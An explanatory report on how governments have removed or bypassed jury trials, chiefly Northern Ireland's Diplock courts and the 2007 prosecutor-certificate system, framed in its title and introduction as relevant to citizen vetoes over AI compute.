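# Abolishing and Bypassing Jury Trials under Intimidation and Political Pressure, and What It Suggests about Lay Vetoes over AI Compute

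## What power does a jury hold, and who can take it away?

A jury is a panel of ordinary people who hear a criminal case and decide whether the defendant is guilty. It took its modern form in England after the Church withdrew its support for trial by ordeal in 1215. In an English trial, twelve jurors sit under a judge who runs the trial and explains the law but has no vote on the verdict. If the jurors acquit, the state cannot punish the defendant, even if its evidence is strong and ministers wanted a conviction. A lay veto is the power of people who hold no office, and who are usually chosen at random, to stop an official act by refusing consent. The jury's power to acquit is probably the longest-running example.

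Governments in Northern Ireland, Russia and Hong Kong, among others, have removed juries from some kinds of case or found ways round them. Their experience is relevant to the newer idea of giving ordinary citizens a similar veto over AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. How long such a veto would last depends partly on what makes the jury's veto work and partly on who can end it.

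### What makes it a veto

Much of a jury's independence comes from random selection. In England, court officials summon people from the electoral register, and at the trial the clerk typically shuffles cards with their names and calls twelve. The government does not know in advance who will sit and cannot appoint people it trusts. Each case also has a new jury, which disbands after the verdict, so officials have no standing body to win over, and jurors don't need to please anyone to be promoted or reappointed.

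Jurors in most countries give no reasons for a verdict, so an official who dislikes an acquittal has no reasoning to attack. Spain is an exception, where jurors list the facts they found proved and briefly explain why. An acquittal is also normally final. An English defendant can appeal against a conviction, but prosecutors cannot appeal on the ground that the jury got an acquittal wrong. Canadian prosecutors may appeal an acquittal on an error of law, but not because the verdict was unreasonable.

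A judge who thinks the evidence is too weak can direct the jury to acquit, but can never direct it to convict, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Rosemary Webster & Ors v The King* (2026). English juries have been able to return verdicts by ten votes to two since 1967, so three jurors can prevent a conviction. If the jury reaches no verdict, the prosecution may try again before a new jury. An acquittal, which ends the case for good, takes ten votes.

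### Bushell's Case

English courts once punished jurors for unwelcome acquittals. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict two Quakers, William Penn (later the founder of Pennsylvania) and William Mead, who were on trial for preaching to an unlawful assembly in Gracechurch Street. The jurors were locked up without food for two nights, according to a plaque at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, that Mr Justice Saini quoted in the High Court's *HM Solicitor General v Trudi Ann Warner* (2024). The trial court then fined each juror 40 marks and ordered those who did not pay to be jailed. Edward Bushell refused to pay, as did John Hammond, Charles Milson and John Baily, who are named in *Jurors v. Judges in Later Stuart England* (1986).

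Bushell sought a writ of habeas corpus, which requires a jailer to justify a detention before a court. Chief Justice John Vaughan's opinion, printed in Howell's State Trials as *Case of the Imprisonment of Edward Bushell*, contains four arguments that matter here.

- The jailers' explanation was that the jury had acquitted against "full and manifest" evidence. They did not set that evidence out, so Vaughan had only the trial court's opinion of it and nothing to judge for himself.
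- Honest people draw opposite conclusions from the same testimony, as judges do from the same case. A juror who acquits against strong evidence has done nothing punishable unless he himself believed the evidence and ignored it.
- If a judge could decide the facts and then order jurors to agree on pain of a fine, the jury would be "but a troublesome delay, great charge, and of no use". One might as well abolish it.
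- Jurors came from the neighbourhood and might know things about the case or the witnesses that the judge did not. The judge therefore could not know what evidence they had acted on.

The argument from local knowledge was already out of date. Simon Stern, in *Between Local Knowledge and National Politics* (2002), notes that England had moved to countywide panels in the sixteenth century, and that the historian John Langbein called Vaughan's reasoning "dishonest nonsense". More importantly, Stern finds that Vaughan never defended a right to disregard the law. The reading that he had came about a decade later, when Charles II's government was prosecuting its Whig opponents for seditious libel and treason. Grand juries, which decided whether a charge should go to trial, kept throwing the cases out. Press licensing had lapsed in 1679, so Whig pamphleteers were free to cite Bushell's Case to justify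 these refusals.

The law of 1670 gave jurors immunity. Nobody set out to give them a power to acquit against the law, but they have it because nobody may punish them, overrule them or make them explain themselves. This makes the veto sturdier in one way, since no single rule creates it. It also lets a government weaken the veto by changing any of several procedural rules, without announcing an attack on juries.

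### Jury equity and the Ponting verdict

A jury can acquit against the law or the evidence and give no reasons. English lawyers call this power jury equity, and Americans call it jury nullification. English judges still disagree about its standing. In the Warner case, the Solicitor General wanted to bring contempt proceedings against a retired social worker who had stood outside a London court with a placard telling jurors that they had an absolute right to acquit according to conscience. Saini refused permission and described jury equity as "an established feature of our constitutional landscape". In January 2026, the Court of Appeal heard an appeal by five climate protesters whom a jury had convicted of breaking windows at JP Morgan. It read Bushell's Case as an immunity from punishment and not as a right to defy the evidence, and thought any such right inconsistent with the juror's oath.

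The disagreement makes less difference in the jury room than it might seem, because both courts accept that a judge may not order a conviction and that nobody may punish jurors for their verdict. The House of Lords settled the first point only in 2005. Jurors can still be prosecuted for how they behave during the trial. Under section 20C of the Juries Act 1974, a juror commits an offence by intentionally behaving in a way that reasonably suggests an intention to decide on something other than the evidence, so jurors who plan to acquit on conscience risk prosecution if they say so.

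Officials and judges call an acquittal perverse when they think it contradicts the evidence. The Court of Appeal uses the term only when the facts are undisputed and the law, applied to them, should lead to a conviction. The stricter definition is better for assessing a government's complaints about its juries. If any fact was in dispute, the jurors may have had a doubt, and since they give no reasons, nobody can show otherwise.

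The acquittal of Clive Ponting in February 1985 is probably about as close to the strict definition as a real case will come. Ponting, a senior Ministry of Defence official, had given an opposition member of Parliament, Tam Dalyell, information about a British submarine's sinking of the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano during the Falklands War. Prosecutors charged him under section 2 of the Official Secrets Act 1911. The defence admitted the disclosure, as *Briton's Trial Opens for Breach of Secrets Act* reports, but argued that telling a member of Parliament was not against the interests of the state. Mr Justice McCowan all but closed off that defence by directing the jury that the state's interests were the same as the policy of the government of the day. The Spectator's *Houdini Ponting* suggests that any odds shorter than 50 to 1 against an acquittal would have seemed ungenerous. McCowan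 discussed ordering the jury to convict, according to The Independent, but did not do so, and the jury found Ponting not guilty.

No one knows why the jury acquitted Clive Ponting. *Government Secrecy*, an article in the Los Angeles Times, treated the verdict as a finding, in effect, that civil servants answer primarily to Parliament. The Spectator's correspondent did not believe any of the instant explanations. The Attorney-General, Sir Michael Havers, told the House of Commons that the judge had stated the law correctly, that the verdict set no precedent, and that prosecutions under the Act would continue case by case, according to Hansard (1985), the record of parliamentary debates. The jury had spared Ponting punishment, but the offence remained law. Irish Legal News' *Clive Ponting's timely legal legacy* credits the trial with the reform of the Act in 1989, but that took four years and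 an Act of Parliament.

### Juries and mixed courts

Many countries bring lay people into criminal trials without giving them this kind of veto. In a mixed court, lay members deliberate and vote with professional judges on both guilt and sentence. Around 2010, 24 of the 47 member states of the Council of Europe used mixed courts, including France, Germany and Italy. Ten had traditional juries and 14 had no lay judging. Norway is counted under both mixed courts and juries because it kept juries for serious appeals.

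Lay members of a mixed court can vote to acquit, and may be able to block a conviction if they have enough votes. But a professional judge deliberates with them, hears their doubts, and can answer with an authority that lay people lack. Acquitting on conscience, against the law the judge has just explained, must be much harder with the judge present. A government that replaces juries with mixed courts can truthfully claim that citizens still take part in justice, while giving up little power.

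### Who can take the power away

In England, Parliament can take away a jury's power by an ordinary Act. Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the 2005 case, said that the public had welcomed acquittals such as Ponting's quite as much as it had resented them, but that a "significant problem" would no doubt call for legislative scrutiny of the jury's role. In 2001, Sir Robin Auld's review of the criminal courts had proposed that the law should declare, by statute if necessary, that juries have no right to acquit in defiance of the law. Parliament did not adopt that proposal, but in the Criminal Justice Act 2003 it allowed a judge to sit without a jury where there is a real and present danger of jury tampering. When defendants in an armed robbery case challenged the procedure, the Lord Chief Justice answered that the right at stake concerned the mode of trial and not its fairness. The passage appears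 in the European Court of Human Rights' *Twomey, Cameron and Guthrie v. the United Kingdom* (2013).

Elsewhere the jury is entrenched in a constitution, so an ordinary law cannot remove it. The United States is the best-known example. Belgium's constitution of 1831 required juries for all serious crimes and for political and press offences, and the rule remains. Entrenchment makes removal slower and more public, but not impossible. In 1999 Belgium amended the article to exclude press offences with a racist or xenophobic motive.

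International human rights law gives jury trial almost no protection. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial but doesn't mention juries. Coen (2014), in *'With Cat-Like Tread'*, points out that the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Turkey, all early signatories, had no juries, and that the British delegation never asked for the Convention to mention them. When two men complained about their trial in Ireland's juryless Special Criminal Court, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened such complaints, replied in 1980 that a fair hearing under Article 6 does not include trial by jury. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, which can be a judge sitting alone.

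If anything, the European treaty has pushed the other way. In 2009 judges in Strasbourg ruled that a Belgian murder trial was unfair because the defendant could not understand the conviction from the jury's bare answers, and Belgium began to require reasons that same year. The Strasbourg court later accepted that jurors need not give reasons, as long as the accused can understand the verdict from the rest of the trial. Making verdicts understandable helps defendants, but a jury that has to explain itself loses some of its freedom to acquit without a reason it could defend.

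### Six ways of removal

Bushell's Case ended the punishment of jurors for their verdicts, so a government that wants to remove a jury's veto must instead control whether a jury sits, who is on it, or whether its verdict stands. Most of the methods below lead to a juryless trial, in which one or more judges decide a serious charge that would normally go to a jury.

- Outright abolition: the legislature ends jury trial for every charge.
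- Exclusion by offence: a law removes juries from every case on a list of crimes, whoever the defendant is. Northern Ireland's Diplock courts began this way in 1973.
- Exclusion by certificate: an official decides that one particular case will go ahead without a jury. Someone else on the same charge may still get one.
- Change of forum: prosecutors or legislators send a case to a court that never had a jury, by changing the charge, the court's powers or the place of trial. Such a court is often close at hand, since magistrates sitting without juries try the vast majority of criminal offences in the United Kingdom.
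- Undoing the verdict afterwards: the jury sits and acquits, and a higher court or the legislature then sets the acquittal aside, usually so that prosecutors can start again.
- Control over who sits: officials keep the jury but shape its membership, through eligibility rules, background checks or challenges to individual jurors. Special Branch, the police's political and security arm, vetted the potential jurors in the Ponting case, and the twelve who sat acquitted anyway.

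## Why did Northern Ireland remove juries in 1973, and did verdicts change?

Northern Ireland stayed in the United Kingdom when the rest of the island became independent in the 1920s. Most of its Protestant majority wanted to remain British, and much of its Catholic minority preferred a united Ireland. From 1969 the dispute turned violent. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought to end British rule, and Loyalist groups such as the Ulster Volunteer Force (UVF) and the Ulster Defence Association (UDA) used violence to keep it. In August 1971 the regional government began to intern suspects, holding them without trial on a minister's order. The violence grew worse, and in March 1972 the British government suspended the regional government and took over direct rule from London.

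### Seven weeks of inquiry

That autumn William Whitelaw, the minister in charge of Northern Ireland, appointed a commission under Lord Diplock, a senior judge. The other members were a scholar of evidence law, a former trade union leader and a former Home Office minister. The commission was asked to find ways of bringing terrorists to justice "otherwise than by internment". It examined the use of juries while working out which cases could be tried in court instead of being dealt with by detention.

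The Diplock Commission first met on 20 October 1972 and finished within seven weeks of its appointment. It received three written representations. Most of its evidence was given orally and in private by people who ran the justice system, civil servants and army officers, nearly all of whom spoke to it in London. Lord Diplock visited Northern Ireland twice, for two days each time. The commission's *Report of the Commission to consider legal procedures* (1972) omits both the evidence and the names of those who gave it. The secrecy was understandable when gunmen were killing witnesses, but it meant that nobody outside the commission could check what its members had heard.

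The Diplock Commission concluded that the main obstacle to convicting terrorists was the intimidation of witnesses. A gunman had shot one witness dead at home, in front of his child, the day before he was due to testify. With rare exceptions, prosecutors could win only if they had testimony from soldiers or police, physical evidence such as fingerprints, or a confession. The commission conceded that abolishing the jury would "do nothing in itself" about witness intimidation.

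### The evidence against juries

The commission discussed juries in seven paragraphs, 35 to 41. Its members had heard no complaints of plainly perverse convictions, and complaints of plainly perverse acquittals were "rare". They thought this was partly because judges in Northern Ireland had begun withdrawing doubtful cases from juries much more freely than English judges did.

The Diplock Commission worried about who sat on juries. Jurors were threatened as well as witnesses, "though not to the same extent", and people who had not been threatened were also afraid. "A frightened juror is a bad juror", the commission wrote, even if he is in no actual danger. Prosecutors had responded by moving trials or by rejecting jurors from areas where the IRA was strong, usually Catholic areas. Protestants already outnumbered Catholics by about two to one and were more likely to own enough property to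 qualify for jury service. Defendants and prosecutors also rejected individual jurors more often than in England. As a result, the juries that tried Republicans were mostly, and sometimes entirely, Protestant.

A jury like that might wrongly convict a Republican or wrongly acquit a Loyalist. A judge could prevent the wrongful conviction by withdrawing the case, but nothing could prevent the wrongful acquittal. Loyalist violence was rising, and the commission feared more such trials. It concluded that the jury system "may not yet have broken down", but that the time had come to act before it did.

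The commission removed the jury mainly because of a forecast. Its seven paragraphs on juries contain no count of acquittals or threatened jurors, and no example of a verdict that its members thought perverse. Elsewhere they complained that significant numbers of guilty people were going free, but they blamed rules of evidence that judges applied. In one case, police found a gun in a bedroom that three brothers shared, and none of the brothers testified. The jury convicted all three, but the appeal court set the convictions aside because the evidence was insufficient against any one of them. The commission considered at length whether witnesses could testify in secret, but in its paragraphs on juries it did not ask whether courts could hide jurors' names, as some have done elsewhere.

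### What Parliament heard

Whitelaw accepted the recommendations in principle on the day they were published, 20 December 1972. According to Hansard (1972), the Labour MP Peter Archer suggested that a case should lose its jury only if a judge certified that the ordinary process would run into difficulties. Whitelaw promised to consider it, but the government's bill instead removed juries for a list of offences.

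When the House of Commons debated the bill in April 1973, Sir Elwyn Jones, a former Attorney General, asked how many trials had ended in acquittal and how many of those acquittals the government thought perverse. Ian Paisley, a unionist MP and Protestant preacher, asked whether there was definite evidence of perverse verdicts. Whitelaw said only that some verdicts were "rather hard to understand" and that what might happen in future could matter more than the past.

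The Attorney General, Sir Peter Rawlinson, gave a fuller answer at the end of the debate (Hansard, 1973). He said IRA men had visited jurors at home and warned them not to convict. After one jury convicted an IRA bomber, bombers attacked a juror's garage three times and finally destroyed it. Both sides packed courtrooms with supporters. Rawlinson also listed five acquittals of Loyalists, most or all of them in Armagh, that he and his officials thought contrary to the evidence. In one case, the cargo of a hijacked lorry had turned up in a UDA club with documents in the defendant's handwriting. By Rawlinson's monthly figures from November 1972, about 44 per cent of those charged came from the Protestant side, so the commission's forecast was also starting to look sound.

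These examples are far more specific than anything in the commission's paragraphs on juries, though they came from the staff of the prosecuting authority that had lost the cases. Rawlinson reasonably pointed out that people who threaten jurors make sure nobody sees them do it. He gave no total for acquittals, but he did have totals for cases lost to the rules of evidence. Prosecutors in Belfast had dropped 55 since the start of 1972, mainly because a confession was inadmissible. Another 39 had been abandoned or had ended in acquittal because explosives were found in a shared house and none of the residents was required to explain them.

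The government's better argument was that suspects whom the courts could not try would be detained instead. Under the detention system that had replaced internment, a minister signed an interim order and a legally qualified commissioner then decided the case in private, often on reports from informants whom the detainee could not question. By 12 April 1973 the commissioners had dealt with 451 people and released 106. A defendant before a judge sitting alone would get a public trial and a lawyer who could cross-examine the witnesses, and the prosecution would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. That was a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise have been detained but a loss for someone who would otherwise have had a jury, and the bill treated both alike. The bill also kept detention for people whom no court could convict. MPs approved it at this stage by 155 votes to 18.

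### The 1973 Act

The Northern Ireland (Emergency Provisions) Act 1973 created what people soon called Diplock courts, which began work that October. They were the ordinary criminal courts under different rules:

- **Scheduled offences.** The Act had a list, or schedule, of crimes that armed groups commonly committed. Anyone facing trial in the higher courts for a listed crime lost the jury, whatever the motive. For some of the offences the Attorney General could certify that a particular case had nothing to do with the emergency, and the defendant then got a jury after all.
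- **One judge.** The commission had rejected panels of judges. Northern Ireland had only 14 suitable judges, and a panel would have to confer before every ruling on the evidence.
- **Reasons.** A judge who convicted had to give a judgment stating why, under section 2(5) of the *Northern Ireland (Emergency Provisions) Act 1973* (1973). The subsection has no equivalent for acquittals.
- **Appeal as of right.** A convicted defendant could appeal without first asking a court for permission.
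- **Confessions.** Northern Irish judges had been excluding confessions that followed questioning designed to make reluctant suspects talk. The new rule admitted a confession unless the police had obtained it by torture or by inhuman or degrading treatment.
- **Possession.** A person found in a house or car with weapons could now have to prove that he did not know about them.

The commission thought that some of the new rules of evidence would be easier to apply without a jury. It also thought the possession rule was unlikely to lead to innocent people being convicted, partly because a judge would be trying the case. Removing the jury therefore helped the government to loosen the rules of evidence, which makes it much harder to tell which change affected verdicts.

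### The Gardiner Committee

In 1974 a committee under Lord Gardiner, a former Lord Chancellor, reviewed the Act. It worked more openly than the Diplock Commission, although it too met in private and withheld its evidence. It received written submissions from 61 individuals and organisations, heard 97 witnesses, and held half of its ten hearings in Northern Ireland. The Gardiner Committee's *Report of a Committee to consider, in the context of civil liberties* (1975) describes jury trial as the best form of trial for serious cases and recommends restoring it as soon as possible. But the committee wanted single judges to keep trying scheduled offences for the time being. Shootings had fallen from 10,628 in 1972 to 3,052 in the first eleven months of 1974, but they were still frequent.

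The committee did not accept that trial without a jury was a basic violation of human rights. It had heard nothing to suggest that the new confession rule had caused a miscarriage of justice, and it relied on judges to exclude confessions that would be unfair to the defendant. It was much less comfortable with detention, which it said could not remain a long-term policy. The government phased out detention during 1975.

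One of the commission's reasons for removing juries, the risk of perverse acquittals, weakened in 1974, when the government abolished the property qualification and court officials began to draw jurors at random from the electoral register. After that, according to *The Jury System in Contemporary Ireland* (Jackson, Quinn and O'Malley, 1999), defenders of the Diplock courts relied mostly on the other reason, intimidation. Critics had complained from the beginning that the commission lacked empirical evidence for either. When researchers later surveyed 237 people who had done jury service in Belfast, 40 per cent recalled being worried about serving, but none gave intimidation as the reason, and none alleged that other jurors had discriminated on religious or political grounds. This is only mild evidence against the commission's fears, because these jurors had sat only in ordinary cases and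 none had tried an IRA man.

The role of the Diplock courts changed when detention ended in 1975. The commission had designed them to work alongside detention, which was used for suspects nobody dared to testify against. The police now had to bring those suspects to court, and usually needed a confession to do it. The background note to Korff's *The Diplock Courts in Northern Ireland*, a study by a Dutch lawyer for Amnesty International, traces the importance of confessions to this change. An official inquiry later confirmed that some suspects had suffered injuries in police custody that were not self-inflicted. Most contested cases now depended on the confession rule, which Gardiner had thought nearly harmless.

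### Acquittal rates

Ministers released official acquittal figures piecemeal, in written answers to MPs. The 1974 rate comes from Hansard (1975) and the later figures for judges from Hansard (1984). The figures for Northern Ireland's juries come from a separate answer in Hansard (1984), and those for England and Wales from Hansard (1986).

| Period | Who decided | Pleaded not guilty | Acquitted | Rate |
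|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Judge alone, Northern Ireland | not given | not given | 23.8% |
| 1983 | Judge alone, Northern Ireland | 180 | 61 | 34% |
| January to April 1984 | Judge alone, Northern Ireland | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| 1983 | Jury, Northern Ireland | 176 | 92 | 52% |
| 1983 | Crown Court, England and Wales | not given | not given | 48% |

The 1983 and 1984 figures for judges count everyone who did not plead guilty as having pleaded not guilty. If prosecutors dropped some of those cases before a verdict, the true acquittal rate was a little higher.

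In 1983, Diplock judges, who sat without juries, acquitted about a third of the defendants who contested their cases, while juries acquitted just over half. Jackson and colleagues also found that juries had generally acquitted more often than Diplock judges. This difference does not establish that a jury would have acquitted the same defendants whom Diplock judges convicted.

Diplock judges tried charges such as shootings, bombings and armed robbery, while juries tried the rest. Confessions and possession cases that would have failed under the ordinary rules could also succeed under the Act, so even a jury would presumably have convicted more often under the Act's rules. Guilty pleas complicate the comparison further, since 466 of the 646 people prosecuted for scheduled offences in 1983 pleaded guilty to the main charge. If people with hopeless cases pleaded guilty more readily in one kind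 of court than in the other, the contested cases in the two courts were not equally strong.

The numbers are also small and fluctuate. Judges acquitted 10 of 18 defendants in early 1984, but that can hardly mean they had suddenly become more lenient than juries. *Northern Ireland's Criminal Trials without Jury* (Rasnic, 1999) gives figures for 1992 that imply judges convicted only 57 of the 195 defendants who went to trial, which is hard to reconcile with other years and may be a counting error. Juries also varied by place. In rural counties such as Fermanagh and Tyrone they sometimes acquitted more than 60 per cent of defendants, so the size of the gap between judges and juries depends on which juries are compared.

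The useful comparison would be with jury verdicts in the same kinds of case before October 1973, which is close to what Elwyn Jones had asked for. Without it, we can say only that the 1973 changes together probably raised the chance of conviction, and nobody can separate the effect of removing the jury from that of the looser rules. Judges sitting alone do not convict more often everywhere. In New South Wales, where such trials usually follow an application in a case with complex or prejudicial evidence, *Effect of judge alone trials* (2024), from the state's crime statistics bureau, BOCSAR, links them to more acquittals. The bureau's researchers could not rule out that weaker prosecution cases explained the difference.

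### How judges decided

John Jackson and Sean Doran, two legal academics in Belfast, tried to find out what lay behind the percentages. For *Judge Without Jury* (1995), they closely observed a series of jury trials and Diplock trials and interviewed judges and barristers about both. They doubted the government's assumption that a judge could take over the jury's job while the rest of the trial stayed the same.

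Critics often said that Diplock judges became case-hardened, meaning that they stopped taking defences seriously after hearing the same ones every week, whereas each new jury heard them fresh. Doran and Jackson (1995) called this too simple in *Diplock courts*, a newspaper article about the study. They found that judges took a narrower and more legalistic view of the evidence than juries did. A jury might consider the merits of a case broadly, but some judges said that they could not let sentiment get the better of them. Judges also sometimes lacked the life experience to see how a defendant's explanation could be true. Still, some barristers preferred a judge for certain sexual cases, and some thought judges were more alert to the dangers of eyewitness identification.

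The acquittal figures don't support the idea that judges steadily became more inclined to convict. The acquittal rate was higher in 1983 than in 1974, though the two rates are based on different ways of counting cases. Judges' habit of reasoning strictly from the law matters more for a lay veto. A judge who reasons this way will rarely acquit a defendant who is guilty under the law, so this kind of acquittal, which was open to the jury in the Ponting case, mostly disappears even if no judge becomes biased.

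A judge sitting alone also knew things that a jury would not have known. In a jury trial, the jurors leave the room while the judge decides whether to admit a confession, and if he excludes it they never hear it. A Diplock judge who excluded a confession had already read it, and then had to reach a verdict as though he had not. *The Administration of Justice in Northern Ireland* (Blackwell, 1988), a confidential study for the government, suggested restarting such trials before a different judge.

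### The supergrass trials

In the early 1980s the police found a substitute for confessions. Members of armed groups agreed to testify against their former comrades in return for immunity or a light sentence, and sometimes money and a new identity. Newspapers called them supergrasses, while officials preferred "converted terrorists". In an ordinary trial the judge would warn the jury that it was dangerous to convict on an accomplice's word without independent support, but Diplock trials had no jury, so the judge had to give himself that warning.

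*"Converted Terrorist" Trials*, an internal government note (Chesterton, 1985), records 25 supergrass trials by the end of 1985. That was a small number compared with the 1,085 cases that reached the higher criminal courts in 1984 alone, but some of the trials had many defendants. In August 1983 a judge jailed 22 people on the evidence of one IRA member, Christopher Black.

Other judges provided the check on supergrass convictions. In January 1984 the Court of Appeal ruled in the McCormick case that a supergrass's evidence needed corroboration of a "clear and compelling kind". In July 1986 it quashed the convictions of 18 of the 22 people jailed in the Black case. Blackwell reports that 43 per cent of all appeals in scheduled cases succeeded that year. The supergrass cases probably account for part of that, although the figure combines appeals against conviction and sentence.

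The trials damaged confidence in the courts among both Catholics and Protestants. In a newspaper poll in early 1985, 57 per cent of Catholics and 9 per cent of Protestants thought the legal system unfair. Blackwell noted that both communities particularly resented the use of supergrasses at the time. By January 1988, when Blackwell wrote, the trials had ended, and the study proposed a law against convicting anyone in a Diplock court on an accomplice's unsupported word. The right of appeal in the 1973 Act had worked in the Black case, but only after the people convicted had spent nearly three years in prison.

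## Why has Northern Ireland's temporary measure lasted more than fifty years?

The Diplock courts outlasted the conflict that produced them. The IRA and the main Loyalist groups declared ceasefires in 1994, and the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 led to a power-sharing government, but judges went on trying scheduled offences alone until 2007. The number of cases did fall. Lord Caine, a former Northern Ireland minister, said in a House of Lords debate that it peaked at about 300 a year in the 1980s (reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, 2025). It averaged 64 a year in the system's last five years, according to *Non-Jury Trials* (2024), a consultation paper from the Northern Ireland Office, the UK government department responsible for the region.

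Ministers could have let juryless trial end there, but they kept a smaller version. Lord Carlile, then the independent reviewer of terrorism law, had advised that the courts should continue in principle. He told the Lords that critics called the result the "I can't believe it's not Diplock" courts.

### The prosecutor's certificate

Under the *Justice and Security (Northern Ireland) Act 2007*, exclusion by certificate replaced exclusion by offence. Everyone on trial for a serious crime now starts with the expectation of a jury. The police or the prosecution service can then ask the head of that service, the Director of Public Prosecutions, to certify that one particular trial will go ahead without one. The Director must first suspect that at least one of these conditions applies:

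1. The defendant belongs, or once belonged, to a proscribed organisation (a group that the government has banned as terrorist), or is an associate of someone who does or did.
2. Someone committed the offence on behalf of a proscribed organisation, or such an organisation had a part in it.
3. Someone tried to prejudice the investigation or prosecution, on behalf of a proscribed organisation or with its help.
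4. The offence had some connection, even an indirect one, with religious or political hostility between people or groups.

The Director must also be satisfied that this creates a risk that a trial with a jury might impair the administration of justice.

An associate can be a spouse, a former partner, a relative or a friend, so a friend of someone who left the IRA in 1975 meets the first condition. The Director is therefore limited mostly by the requirement of a risk. That requirement is easy to meet, because the Director needs only to see a chance that something might go wrong, and the Act does not define what.

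A judge then sits alone, usually in Belfast, with all the powers of a jury, and may not hold the certificate against the defendant. The 1973 Act's rules on reasons and appeals still apply. Apart from human rights claims, a court may hear a challenge to the certificate only on grounds of dishonesty, bad faith or "other exceptional circumstances", such as an error of law. The defendant learns which conditions the Director relied on, but may never see the intelligence behind the decision. By contrast, under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which also applies in Northern Ireland, a judge decides whether to hold a trial without a jury, and prosecutors must bring admissible evidence of a danger of jury tampering.

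### Nine renewals

The power to issue certificates expires after two years unless the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland extends it by an order that both Houses of Parliament approve. The Act sets no limit on the number of extensions. It came into force on 1 August 2007, and the explanatory note to the draft renewal order (2025) lists eight earlier orders, one every second year from 2009. The ninth, published in July 2025, extends the power until 31 July 2027 (TSO, 2025).

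When ministers renewed the non-jury trial provisions in 2021, they hoped "that it will be the last", according to Irish Legal News. In June 2025 the junior minister Fleur Anderson told MPs that the provisions "were designed to be temporary" and acknowledged that she was asking for a ninth renewal (Hansard, 2025). No speaker opposed it in either House. Lord Caine, who had taken the 2023 order through the Lords, said he could probably repeat that speech almost word for word. Baroness Ritchie, who comes from Northern Ireland's Irish nationalist community, spoke of déjà vu and asked when juries would return, but the minister gave no date.

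The government had consulted the public first and received 17 responses. By its own count, nine supported or accepted renewal, three objected and five did neither. Most of those in favour said they were reluctant. The Northern Ireland Office's *Non-Jury Trials* (2025), its response to the consultation, lists respondents including MI5, the police, the prosecution service, the Lady Chief Justice, the lawyers' professional bodies, two political parties and one professor. None of the 17 wrote simply as a member of the public, the group from which jurors are drawn.

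Renewing the power is politically safer for a minister than letting it lapse. A minister who lets it lapse will be blamed if a gunman then threatens a juror. Renewal takes a jury away from perhaps a dozen defendants a year, most of whom have little support in Parliament, and it relieves the people who run the courts. The expiry date forces a debate every two years, but the question is always whether it is safe to stop now, and there is always some recent violence to cite.

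Marie Breen-Smyth, who reviewed the Act's operation until 2024, recommended setting a final expiry date and giving the police and courts notice so they could prepare. Hilary Benn, then Secretary of State, did not set a date, but asked officials to spend the next two years studying how Northern Ireland could move away from the provisions. The latest annual review, by Byrne (2026), covers the year to July 2025. By September 2026 the Secretary of State was Sir Chris Bryant (4ni, *Judge-Led Review Ordered Into Parades Commission After Drumcree Ruling*, 2026). As of early December there was no sign of a decision about a tenth renewal. The last two consultations opened in November 2022 and December 2024, so a government seeking renewal would normally be consulting about now.

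The main reason for renewal could weaken before then. According to The Irish Times' *Paramilitaries should receive no financial rewards for disbanding, report says* (2026), a report in October 2026 described a "window of opportunity" for paramilitary groups to disband and recommended a time-limited process for doing so.

### How far the exception has shrunk

The Northern Ireland Office's figures for every third year, and for 2024, are below. The figures for 2024 are provisional.

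| Year | Juryless cases | Share of Crown Court cases | Certificates issued | Certificates refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 64 | 4.5% | 12 | 2 |
| 2010 | 17 | 1.4% | 14 | 0 |
| 2013 | 36 | 1.8% | 23 | 3 |
| 2016 | 12 | 0.7% | 19 | 1 |
| 2019 | 14 | 1.1% | 13 | 1 |
| 2022 | 8 | 0.6% | 22 | 4 |
| 2024 | 10 | 0.7% | 17 | 5 |

The two kinds of figure for a given year do not match, because a case may finish long after the Director signs the certificate and defendants in the same case sometimes get separate certificates.

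Most of the 64 cases in 2007 must have been left over from the Diplock system, because the Director issued only 12 certificates that year. The number of cases was down to 17 by 2009 and has since moved between 8 and 36, so the fall from 64 to 10 is not good evidence that the exception is dying out. The number of certificates has hardly fallen. The Director has issued 18 a year on average, and the Northern Ireland Office found that the slight downward trend was not statistically significant. Benn nevertheless mentioned a small decline since 2022 when explaining the decision to renew.

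The Director refused 12 of the 71 requests decided from 2022 to 2024, about 17 per cent, up from 6 per cent before 2022. This is some evidence that the second stage of the test has begun to have an effect, though the numbers are small.

Ministers treat the figure of under 1 per cent as reassurance, and it shows that prosecutors have not extended the power to ordinary crime. It also helps to explain why the power survives, because a law that took juries from 300 defendants a year would face much more opposition.

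Acquittal rates are also weak evidence for the critics. From 2007 to 2023, judges sitting alone acquitted a higher share of defendants than juries did in eight years, a lower share in eight, and the same share in one. Few defendants were tried without a jury, so the juryless rate varied widely, from 0 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2021. The cases that judges and juries heard also differed, as they did in the 1980s. Still, if judges now convicted much more readily than juries, some sign of it would probably have appeared over 17 years.

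### How could anyone show that juries would be safe?

One respondent in 2025 reported that judges, when asked, knew of no intimidation of jurors or witnesses in the previous two years. This is a weaker argument for returning to ordinary trials in Northern Ireland than it would be elsewhere, because the cases in which paramilitary groups would have most reason to threaten jurors are tried without a jury.

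The objectors thought this was unfair because juryless trial is a departure from the norm, so the government should have to prove that it is needed, rather than critics having to prove that nothing would go wrong without it. They said that the assessment of risk still relied on old experience, and that ministers would wait forever if they were waiting for paramilitary violence to reach zero. The government's supporters took the same lack of evidence as a sign that the measure works. They argued that paramilitaries still frighten victims and witnesses away from the courts, so jurors in the same cases would be frightened too. Testing this would mean using real jurors, and a murder trial might collapse if they were intimidated. The Northern Ireland Office called the objectors' complaints about missing evidence "valid points" but still renewed the measure.

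The judges' report is weak evidence for either side, because judges evidently don't hear about everything that happens outside court. Police recorded 163 offences of intimidating or threatening witnesses in 2021/22, the latest year available, up from 105 in 2007/08, though not all of these involve paramilitaries and the periods do not quite match.

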